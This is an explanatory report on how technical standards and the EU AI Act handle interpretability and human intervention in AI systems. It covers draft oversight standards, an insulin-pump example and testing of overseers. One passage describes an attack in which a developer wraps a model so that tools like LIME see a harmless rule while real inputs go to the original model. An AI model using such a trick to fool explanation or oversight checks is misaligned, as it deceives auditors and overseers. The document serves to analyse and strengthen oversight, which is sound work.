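# Interpretability requirements and built-in human-intervention signals in technical standards for AI

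## What the two requirements mean and what a standard can demand

Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to ask two things of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The first is interpretability, which means that a person should be able to understand how the system arrives at its outputs. The second is human intervention, which means that the system should alert a person when it needs one, and that the person should be able to overrule or stop it. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, contains versions of both for the uses it lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring. Laws of this kind set out the required result and leave most of the engineering detail to technical standards.

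Supplying that detail is hard because engineers have no agreed test for whether a person understands a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights set during training. By contrast, they know how to test whether a machine stops within half a second of a button press.

### Technical standards and how they come to bind

A technical standard is an agreed document of requirements and test methods, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Some standards define a unit, such as the kilogram. Others set out an approved way to carry out a technical process. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) calls these documentary standards, and the AI standards discussed here are of this kind. Checking a product against a standard is called conformity assessment and can involve testing, inspection, auditing or certification.

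Private non-profit bodies, whose members come mainly from industry, write most of the standards. ISO and IEC, two international organisations made up of national standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, writes its own standards, and CEN and CENELEC write them in Europe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) questions whether this arrangement suits AI. A term such as "transparency" requires value judgements as well as technical ones, but membership costs money, drafts are seldom public, and most people with the right expertise already work for the companies concerned.

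The verbs in a standard have legal significance. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A product can therefore conform to a standard without following its "should" statements.

A voluntary standard can become binding, or nearly so, in several ways. A government can write the standard itself and give it the force of law, as the United States does for child car seats. It can also cite a privately maintained standard in its rules, as the US workplace-safety regulator often does. A buyer can include the standard in a contract or call for tenders. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) studies two public procurement texts because they are relatively explicit and private firms tend to copy them. One of these texts,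 Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, took effect in April 2019 and requires a "meaningful explanation" with any decision that denies a benefit or service. Courts create weaker pressure to comply when they treat a standard as the measure of reasonable conduct.

In the EU, standards are tied to the law through the presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC write a standard at the European Commission's request, and an annex maps its clauses to the legal provisions they support. Independent consultants check the mapping. The text becomes a harmonised standard once the EU's Official Journal cites it. If a provider (the body that puts the AI system on the market) follows the standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose another method but must then defend it without that presumption. The precision of the clauses therefore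 matters a great deal. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and invites litigation.

### Four things called interpretability

The word "interpretability" covers at least four different things, and an assessor would examine something different for each.

An inherently interpretable model has a structure that lets a person follow how an input leads to an output. The usual example is a short decision tree, where the reader starts at the top, answers one question at each branch and ends at the result. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such models "self-interpretable" because the model is its own explanation. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine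 learning (ML) models*, notes that millions of parameters do not usually form an intelligible structure, even when a person can read every one. Shen and colleagues judged inherently interpretable models feasible for tables and other simple, structured data, and found the work on images and audio still at an early stage.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME, a widely used method, runs the model on many altered versions of one input, fits a simple model to the outputs and reports which features mattered near that input. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have led to a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. Neither requires knowledge of the model's internals, which makes both convenient but open to abuse. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a developer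 wraps a model in code that detects the altered inputs of a tool such as LIME and applies a different, harmless rule to them. The explanation then reflects that rule, even though the original model still processes real applications.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained neural network by finding the internal features and circuits that produce its behaviour. A circuit is a group of connected units that carry out some step of the computation. The research produces findings about one network, often about a small part of it, and an assessor would have to judge them much as a referee judges a scientific paper. In 2023, Shen and colleagues counted circuits among the available tools but found that people still lacked good ways to explore large models with such methods. In 2026, Bisconti and Galisai held that for many AI systems nobody can give a mechanistic explanation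 that engineers would accept as proof of safety.

The fourth thing is a model's written reasoning, the intermediate steps (called a chain of thought) that some language models write out before they answer. This text reads like an explanation and takes no extra work to obtain, but it is itself an output of the model, and the answer may not depend on it. The published edition of ISO/IEC TS 6254 has separate headings for "rationale-based processing" and "rationale generation as auxiliary output". The first appears to cover text that the model uses to produce its answer, and the second text that only accompanies the answer. A reader who sees only the text cannot tell whether the model used it.

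### Signals to a person and functions for a person

A system can have an intervention signal without an intervention function, or the reverse. An intervention signal is a message or alarm from the system alerting a person to step in. An intervention function lets a person disregard, override, reverse or stop what the system does. The emergency brake handle in a railway carriage is a function without a signal, so passengers have to notice the danger themselves. A car's fuel warning light alerts the driver but provides no means of intervening.

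A requirement for a signal has to specify what triggers it. Phillips and colleagues describe two possible triggers, which they call "knowledge limits". The input may lie outside the system's domain, such as a photograph of an apple given to a bird species classifier. Or the input may be of the right kind but the system's confidence falls below a set threshold, as with a photograph of a bird too blurred to identify. In both cases the system withholds a verdict and gives the reason. This spares the user a bad answer, but an intervention signal must also reach someone who may be looking elsewhere and leave that person time to act. The NIST report treats sirens and flashing lights as explanations for an audience that is not paying attention. It also mentions the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alerts. A low alarm threshold therefore carries its own safety risk. Phillips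 and colleagues had found so little work on testing knowledge limits by 2021 that they left the subject out of their review of evaluation methods.

For the opposite direction, Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require interfaces through which operators can inspect the main decision variables, override outputs and record their decisions for audit. ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers the transfer of control between system and person. A stop command also needs a defined end point, which engineers call a safe state, where the system causes no further harm. For a moving vehicle, this is different from switching off.

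Intervention can sometimes help when an explanation does not. Shen and colleagues give the example of someone convinced that a voice-based Covid test gave the wrong result. Explaining which voice features led to the result would help little, but a conventional test would settle whether the result was right.

### What makes a requirement testable

The US standard for child car seats runs to more than 18,000 words. As the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, it even fixes the temperature, between 71 and 82 °C, at which a laboratory must wash the test dummy's clothes. Such detail exists so that two laboratories with the same seat reach the same verdict. A testable requirement has four parts:

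- an object, meaning the exact thing under test, including the version of the model;
- a measurable property of that object;
- a threshold that separates a pass from a fail;
- a test method that an independent party can repeat.

"The model shall be interpretable" only loosely identifies what must be interpretable and specifies nothing else. Drafters can fix this with a design requirement, which prescribes how the model is built; a performance requirement, which prescribes a result; or a process requirement, which prescribes what the provider must do and document. The clauses in the table are illustrations, not quotations from any standard.

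| | Design | Performance | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example clause | The model shall be a decision tree of at most five levels, and each branch shall test one documented input. | Trained users shall predict the model's output on new cases correctly at least 90% of the time, within two minutes per case. | The provider shall record who needs to understand the model and why, test whether they do, and repeat the test after each significant change. |
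| Property | Form and size of the model | Users' accuracy and speed | Existence and quality of the records |
| Threshold | Five levels | 90%, two minutes | Every step has a record |
| Test method | Inspection of the model | Trial with users | Audit |

The design clause is the easiest to check and leaves the least room for dispute. It also rules out every other kind of model, including those not yet invented, and Narayanan and colleagues caution that a standard tied to one AI architecture may not stay useful for long. Even a five-level tree can confuse its users if its inputs are obscure. The process clause suits any technology, but unless another clause attaches a consequence to a failed test, a provider could satisfy it with complete records of a model that nobody understands.

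The performance clause comes closest to the law's aim, and researchers have methods for it. Phillips and colleagues review experiments on "simulatability", in which people receive an input and predict the model's output, or predict how the output would change if the input changed. Researchers record accuracy, time taken and perceived difficulty. In a study of house-price models, people could sometimes simulate a less transparent model better than a more transparent one, perhaps because the more transparent model overloaded them with information. This result should worry anyone who drafts design clauses. Other experiments test whether an explanation matches the model. If an explanation of an image classifier marks certain pixels as important, for example, researchers delete those pixels and measure how far the classifier's score falls. A small fall suggests that the explanation marked the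 wrong pixels.

A small sample also leaves the result uncertain. If users predict 45 of 50 outputs correctly, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, even on the generous assumption that the predictions are independent. The clause would have to specify the number of cases and users, and whether the observed rate or the lower bound of the interval must meet the threshold. Results can also vary because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai propose that laboratories check whether the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, instead of looking for identical outputs.

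They also argue that a general AI standard cannot set meaningful thresholds, because the tolerable error differs between applications such as content moderation and medical diagnosis. They propose that the general standard supply the test methods and a separate profile for each sector set the thresholds. If they are right, a general standard on interpretability will lack one of the four parts until somebody writes the profile.

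Intervention requirements divide in the same way. A design clause can require a stop control on every operator's screen, a performance clause can require the system to reach a safe state within two seconds of the command, and a process clause can require regular drills. For intervention, the performance clause is often the easiest to check, because a tester can time the response.

### How existing texts define the property

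Four general texts already define interpretability or a closely related concept. Of these, IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7001, 2021) comes closest to providing a scale. It applies to physical systems, such as automated vehicles and care robots, and to software such as medical diagnosis tools. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it sets out five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, for each category of stakeholder. The categories include users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A contract could therefore require a high level for investigators and a lower one for bystanders, which is much closer to a threshold than a general requirement for transparency. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active and offers it free, and a commercial index still showed it as the current version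 in August 2026.

The NIST report, finalized in September 2021, is guidance and contains no pass mark. Under its four principles, a system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation), the intended audience understands them (meaningful), they correctly reflect how the system produced the output (explanation accuracy), and the system operates only within its design conditions and with sufficient confidence (knowledge limits). Separating the principles is useful because a system can satisfy the first with a reason that is false or unreadable. The second and third can also conflict, because a full account of the computation may be accurate but useless to a layperson.

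ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, and it offers guidance on methods. The March 2025 draft distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies causes that did affect the decision, from a "justification", which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system relied on it. An "explanation" can be based on either. Under the draft's definitions, then, a justification would satisfy a clause that demands only an explanation, so a drafter who wants the actual causes has to ask for a rationale.

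ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 12792, defines transparency more broadly, as stakeholders receiving relevant information about the system. It classifies that information under context, system, model and dataset. A provider could document every item for a network whose workings nobody can understand. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text without modification as a European standard in November 2025. A presumption of conformity also requires citation in the Official Journal.

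### The dispute over definitions

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing definitions of interpretability are not "actionable", meaning that they do not tell a designer what to build. It cites others who claimed in 2023 that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will.

Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless propose one. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's own way of reasoning, and *τ* a translation from the model's variables into human terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

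*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)).

In words, running the model and translating its output gives the same result as translating the input and letting the person reason. The paper's toy model receives two features of a picture of a digit, which translate as "is a one" and "is red", and returns whether the digit is even. For a zero that is not red, the model returns 1, which translates as "even". A person who hears "not a one, not red" and knows that the only digits are zero and one also concludes "even", so the two paths agree. This is a formal version of the simulatability test. It implies that interpretability is always relative to a user and comes in degrees, since the paths may agree on only some inputs.

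Most models have too many possible inputs to check every one. A picture of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 1.3 × 10^30. The paper wrongly puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is commonly estimated at about 10^80, but it is still too many for any laboratory to check. The paper proposes basing the decision on a small set of human concepts that retain all the information relevant to the task. With ten yes-or-no concepts, the table has only 1,024 rows, which a test team could check.

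For standard-writers, this is progress on two of the four parts, the property and the test method. The definition does not settle the threshold, meaning how much agreement is enough. A harder problem is that the short table covers only the step from concepts to decision, so a tester must still establish that the model's "red" picks out the same objects as the person's. If a neural network extracts the concepts from raw images, the tester must again rely on samples for that check. The method is therefore much more useful for models designed around concepts from the start than for large networks that already exist.

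### Five questions for every case

Credit scores, automated cars, chatbots and factory machines differ in almost everything that a standard would need to fix. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who must understand what? A developer looking for a fault, an operator with seconds to decide and a rejected applicant need different kinds of interpretability.
2. What triggers the signal? It may be an unfamiliar input, low confidence, a planned action above some level of risk, or something the person says.
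3. How long does the person have, and what does the system do if nobody responds?
4. How would an independent assessor test compliance, and which of the object, property, threshold and test method are missing?
5. What is the evidence that people do understand, notice and act in time when they use the real system?

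## The EU AI Act and its draft standards on transparency and human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates high-risk AI systems much as older EU laws regulate lifts or toys. The provider must meet a list of requirements before putting the system on the market, and the deployer, the body that uses the system, has further duties. Article 13 on transparency, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 86 on explanations of decisions and recital 73 in the preamble all bear on interpretability or intervention. They specify who must be able to understand a system and what those people must be able to do, but they contain almost no time limits, thresholds or test methods. The Act leaves those to the harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC are still writing.

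### What the Act requires

Article 13 protects deployers by requiring high-risk systems to operate transparently enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Much of the article concerns the instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the oversight measures under Article 14. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" imply that some high-risk systems will not have this ability.

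Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. Its first paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a design that people can oversee effectively. The third paragraph gives the provider two routes. It can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", or it can identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and either route may suffice. The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

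- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

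The list covers interpretability and every kind of intervention function, but it does not expressly require an intervention signal. As the article stands, the overseer has to notice anomalies using whatever interface the provider supplies.

Recital 73 comes closer to requiring a signal, although recitals create no duties of their own and only explain a law's purpose and guide courts in reading it. It describes mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer about whether, when and how to intervene. Such mechanisms would have to do more than warn that something is wrong. The overseer of a dosing system, for example, also needs to know whether to recheck a blood value, enter a dose by hand or stop the system.

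The same recital provides that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in operational constraints that it cannot override, and should respond to its human operator. A maximum dose fixed in a separate controller would be one such constraint. Engineers can test it without understanding the model, by giving the system inputs that should push it over the limit and checking that the limit holds.

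Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits. A person can request an explanation if a deployer relies on such a system for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

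Explaining the main elements of a decision can involve much less than explaining the model. A bank might tell an applicant that a credit score counted heavily, and that low income and a short credit history were decisive, without knowing how the model combined income and credit history. In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) cite scholars who have found that the right to an explanation can be read more narrowly than intended. They also object that individuals have little else to rely on. Anyone may complain under the Act, but the authority need not investigate or even reply.

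### Why an opaque model can comply

None of these provisions requires an inherently interpretable model. A provider can put a deep neural network on the market with good instructions for use, published error rates and a separate tool that generates post-hoc explanations. Such a tool fits Article 14's reference to "the interpretation tools and methods available". The Act sets no test of whether an explanation matches what the model computed. The word "correctly" in Article 14 could still give a regulator grounds to object to a false explanation, since an overseer misled by it has not interpreted the output correctly.

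On a stricter reading, the Act excludes some models from high-risk uses because of their results, without prescribing how developers build them. If a network's errors follow no pattern that its developers can describe, no instructions could give an overseer a proper understanding of its limitations, so the provider could not lawfully sell it for a high-risk use.

The provider can reasonably answer that "relevant capacities and limitations" are facts about behaviour. A doctor who knows that a dosing system becomes unreliable during fever knows a relevant limitation, and does not need to know which parts of the network cause it. The provider can add that the duty applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". This answer will probably succeed for most systems. It is weakest where failures are rare, severe and hard to predict, because a list of known failure conditions gives little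 protection against unknown ones.

The qualifying phrases weaken the oversight requirements to different degrees. "When technically feasible" limits only the measures that the provider builds in. A provider that cannot build any must still identify measures for the deployer, because the duty of effective oversight in the first paragraph has no such exception. "As appropriate and proportionate" is a broader limit because it applies to the whole list of what overseers must be able to do. Some flexibility is necessary because some actions cannot be reversed, such as injecting a dose of insulin. But an assessor must show that a missing function was appropriate before failing a product for lacking it.

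Article 14's only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, which an assessor can check easily. EU or national lawmakers may lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

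### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft European standard ("prEN") prEN 18229-3 is the main attempt to turn Article 14 into engineering requirements. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, developed it. DIN, the German standards body, published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN sells the draft from €105.20, but the contents page is free (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The headings on that page show which subjects the draft covers, but not what a provider must do about them.

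The table sets those headings, from the contents page that DIN publishes, beside the Act.

| Question | Article 14 and recital 73 | Headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must understand what? | Overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output | Output interpretation support for designated persons; training material for designated persons |
| What triggers the signal? | No trigger; the recital describes mechanisms that inform the overseer | Identification of risk scenarios; alert-triggered intervention measures |
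| How long does the person have? | No time | Reaction timeframe; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention |
| What can the person do? | Disregard, override, reverse, or stop in a safe state | Disregard; override; reverse; safe state transition |
| How would an assessor test it? | No method | Testing for automation bias |

The most important addition is the heading on reaction time. Article 14 requires that a person can intervene, but someone alerted two seconds before the damage occurs can do so only in theory. Whatever the draft's wording, a testable clause would have to compare the time between the alert and the harm with the time the person needs to notice the alert, understand it and act, plus the time the system needs to respond. If harm follows 30 minutes after an alert, and a doctor on call takes 25 minutes to answer and 10 to decide, even a clear alert comes too late.

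The heading on infeasible real-time intervention matters for the same reason. Some systems act too fast for any person to react, and others act too often for anyone to review each action. A strict clause would protect the public by requiring the provider of such a system to reduce the risk in another way or keep the product off the market. A lenient clause would accept a written statement that intervention was infeasible, which would protect the provider instead.

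The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Only alert-triggered intervention depends on an intervention signal. The rules for selecting a measure are important because a provider that could choose retrospective review for a system that causes immediate harm would formally comply with the oversight requirement while defeating its purpose. Those rules appear under a separate heading, "Selection and documentation of measures".

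Page numbers show roughly how detailed each part is. The subclause on testing for automation bias shares page 21 with four other headings, so it is too short to contain a full experimental protocol. Remote biometric identification takes up more than two pages. An annex maps the clauses to the Act, which will determine how far a presumption of conformity can extend if the Commission later cites the standard.

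### The drafts on transparency, logging and risk

Transparency has moved between parts of the prEN 18229 series. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor still expected Part 1 to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. An earlier DIN project page assigned Part 2 to accuracy and robustness. By March 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, transparency had moved to Part 3, alongside human oversight. Part 2 now covers transparency alone.

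Part 2 is meant to provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on the transparency of AI systems in any sector, mainly for the organisations that put them on the market. This is according to a two-sentence description on the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of StandICT.eu, an EU-backed project that supports standards experts. The entry has no enquiry date and does not mention levels of transparency or test methods. It therefore remains unclear whether assessors will ever have a fixed standard for "sufficiently transparent" under Article 13.

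Work on logging is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, has reached the enquiry stage, in which national bodies comment. It covers which events a system must record, how to store and protect the records, and when to reassess the choice of events. It has separate headings for hazardous situations, monitoring after sale, and support for deployers who monitor a system in operation. Investigators have to rely on logs to find out whether an alert went out and how long the person took to respond, but logs do not help an overseer understand a model or stop it in time.

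A fourth draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, also affects the thresholds. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. The oversight draft's contents page lists headings on integration with risk management and on limits to residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures. If the oversight clauses take their thresholds from the provider's own risk criteria, the provider will largely decide what its own product must achieve to comply. The sector profiles that Bisconti and Galisai propose would be one way to prevent this.

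The risk management draft and the logging draft, prEN 18229-1, are both dated May 2026, but the risk management draft still refers to prEN 18229-1 by its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". Readers who follow that reference for the oversight requirements will find a document on logging instead.

### An insulin pump under Article 14

AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 with two invented examples, a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes amounts of public aid for families. The pump system collects a patient's blood values and proposes the next dose. A doctor compares the proposal with those values and approves or adjusts it. The patient fills the pump with the approved amount and administers it only after this review.

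AESIA calls this arrangement human-in-the-loop and generally recommends it for high-risk uses. It advises against human-on-the-loop oversight for these uses because the system acts first and a person can reverse the action only later, when the harm may be hard to undo. In both arrangements, the system must record what it proposed or did and what the person finally decided. It must also have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, which does not rule out a continuity plan to restore the service.

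Some of the intervention functions suit the pump better than others. A doctor can disregard or override a proposed dose. The dose can be reversed until it is injected, but after that the patient can only counteract the insulin, for instance with sugar. Stopping the pump needs particular care, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. Its safe state therefore has to be something other than "off", perhaps a preset background rate, or an alarm together with a supply of insulin for injection by hand. Intervening in the aid system is much simpler, since an official can correct a wrong award and pay the difference.

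AESIA's guide introduces the pump with a question about a faulty device that misreads the patient's blood. The system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor checking it. The guide's answer is to have a doctor approve the dose, but the doctor relies on blood values collected by the same system. If the faulty reading looks plausible, the wrong dose will look right too. The doctor can catch the error only if the value is visibly abnormal or a second, independent measurement contradicts it. A standard that required a human check without specifying what information the person checks against would not address this failure.

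Timing is the other difficulty. The guide includes procedures for alerts from the system or the patient, but doesn't specify what triggers them or set a maximum response time. The insulin pump in its hypothetical example waits for the doctor's approval, whereas many real automated pumps adjust the insulin flow about every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A doctor with 50 such patients would have to approve 14,400 adjustments a day. Oversight of these pumps has to rely instead on built-in dose limits, alerts for unusual situations and later review of the records. How well that works depends on details that Article 14 leaves open.

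AESIA goes further than the Act on interpretability in one sentence, which requires a design that lets people interpret the system's "reasoning mechanisms". The measures it then recommends are more modest, and a provider could carry out all of them with an opaque model. The provider should move from general to specific information, adapt the language to each audience and use counterfactual explanations. Doctors receive medical detail about whether the doses are working, technicians the same information from a technical perspective, and patients the kind of explanation a doctor would give at a check-up.

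The patient's explanation also goes beyond what Article 86 requires. The article applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover the pump, which is high-risk because it is a medical device. A family refused public aid does have a right to an explanation under the article. Under AESIA's guide, the aid system should be able to show the family why it refused their application and what change in their circumstances would have led to a different result.

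### Testing whether oversight works

Even a full set of functions and explanations does not show that overseers will catch errors. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper with no new data, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) place possible tests of human oversight on a scale from checklists to experiments.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick off, such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether a stop button exists. Checking these items is quick and inexpensive, but a system can pass even if its overseer approves every output. Adding items does not solve the problem, because the list has no natural end. An auditor might also ask about the overseer's skills, the maximum length of a shift or how often to repeat the audit.

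In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and make correct changes. Researchers can also compare different explanations or working conditions to find out which help. These experiments require time and specialist staff, and results from one setting may not transfer to another. For example, a driver who supervises a vehicle has to stay alert for long periods, whereas someone who reviews hiring decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear whether a software update or a change of staff should require a new study.

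Some of the properties are also hard to define. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a person "understands" a system's limitations, and the competing definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because a provider can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible. The same uncertainty may deter small firms from using AI at all, since they cannot afford a compliance department.

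Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That condition seems too weak, because the worst outcome is a clear pass for oversight that does not work, which would not lead to an experiment. The severity of the possible harm would be a better condition. A dosing system would then need a trial with real overseers even if its paperwork was good, and a low-risk tool might not.

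The Spanish guide describes a test of human oversight that AESIA calls "forced error", in which the provider builds in a mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the insulin example, the system proposes an inappropriate dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. Deployers use the mode before release and in training, and analyse the responses to judge whether staff can supervise the system. The mode works only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

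A forced-error test has clear advantages over a training certificate. It measures what people do, other testers can repeat it with the same cases, and it needs no access to the model's internals. As AESIA describes it, however, the test is optional and has no pass mark. Neither the number of errors caught nor overall accuracy is enough on its own. Suppose a test contains 100 proposed doses, 10 of them wrong. A doctor who rejects every dose catches all 10 errors but also rejects 90 correct ones. A doctor who accepts every dose catches no errors and is still right 90% of the time. A usable standard would therefore need two thresholds, one for errors caught and one for correct outputs rejected.

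The test may still overstate the overseer's performance, because people who know they are being tested are likely to look harder and planted errors are more frequent than real ones. If the test contains one error in ten proposals and the live system produces one in a thousand, a good score is weak evidence that the overseer will stay attentive in routine use. Testers could make the test more realistic with longer sessions, rarer errors and cases drawn from real incidents, but this would cost more. A short test with frequent errors is likely to miss automation bias, which researchers have also measured in clinicians.

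### What applies, and from when

So far the Commission has cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, and it covers neither transparency nor human oversight. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The standard specifies a quality management system, meaning the provider's procedures for matters such as governance, documentation and control over the life of a product. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the article on quality management.

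The presumption of conformity puts the burden of proof on the authorities. The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, including transparency, human oversight and quality management. A provider with a certified quality system but an unreadable interface would not be presumed to comply with Article 13 or 14. EN 18286 does not test whether an interface is usable, though good procedures may make that more likely.

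Delays in the standards have already changed the law. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two bodies decided in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. In January 2026, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards would arrive only by April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting guidelines in case they came too late.

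The legislators then postponed the duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites the late standards as one reason the burden on companies is heavier than expected. High-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as the aid system, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the pump. The earlier date is a little under 14 months after the end of the German comment period on the oversight draft. In that time, JTC 21 has to deal with the comments, the national bodies have to approve the text, and the Commission has to review and cite it. If they do not finish, Article 14 will apply anyway, and providers will have to show compliance by other means.

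The Omnibus also reduces the number of systems that must comply. An AI component in a regulated product counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component that only adds convenience, assists users or improves performance does not count. For some products, the Commission may also limit duties under the AI Act where the sector's own law gives equal protection. Medical devices are an obvious candidate, so the rules for the pump may change again before 2028.

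### Criticism of how the standards are written

Outsiders have found it hard to follow or influence this work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that confidentiality requirements cover all ongoing projects and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the EU's rules on openness should apply, because the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

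The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman's inquiry on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check each standard before citation. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts. After citation, member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard. But the Commission described standardisation as a private activity that is "market driven and consensus-based", and said that it has no power to interfere in technical content as long as a standard meets the legal requirements. It had earlier told the complainant that the responsible department did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

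This reply is more convincing about errors in a standard than about choices the law leaves open. The Commission can catch a clause that contradicts Article 14 when it reviews the standard. But where the article requires only what is "appropriate", a strict and a lenient rule on reaction time could both pass the review, and the committee's choice between them would determine how much protection a patient gets. Patients therefore have an interest in knowing who argued for which rule. Experts may negotiate less freely if every position becomes public, but that is a better argument against publishing word-for-word records than against publishing a list of members and their employers.

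In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho credited the Commission with clarifying its own role but found that important issues remained, particularly public access to agendas, minutes and the composition of JTC 21. She noted that the Court had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on documents from the drafting stage. On 27 November she went further and asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, a request made public in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

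By then the Commission had proposed a wider reform of standard-setting, which Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) dates to 6 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the reform would give the public free access to standards developed under EU law, add transparency requirements to the process and strengthen the obligation to include civil society and small firms. It would also cut the average development time from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so JTC 21 will probably finish its standard on human oversight under the current rules.

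## Credit scoring, where understandable models are practical

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before there were standards for AI. According to the 1976 legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the purpose was for applicants to learn, for example, that a short residence in the area or a recent job change counted against them, instead of hearing only that they did not meet the lender's standards.

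Credit data also suit understandable models. A lender's records form a table with one row per applicant, and applicants already understand columns such as income and missed payments. Translating the model's variables into human terms, the most troublesome step in the definition by Barbiero and colleagues, is therefore largely complete before training begins.

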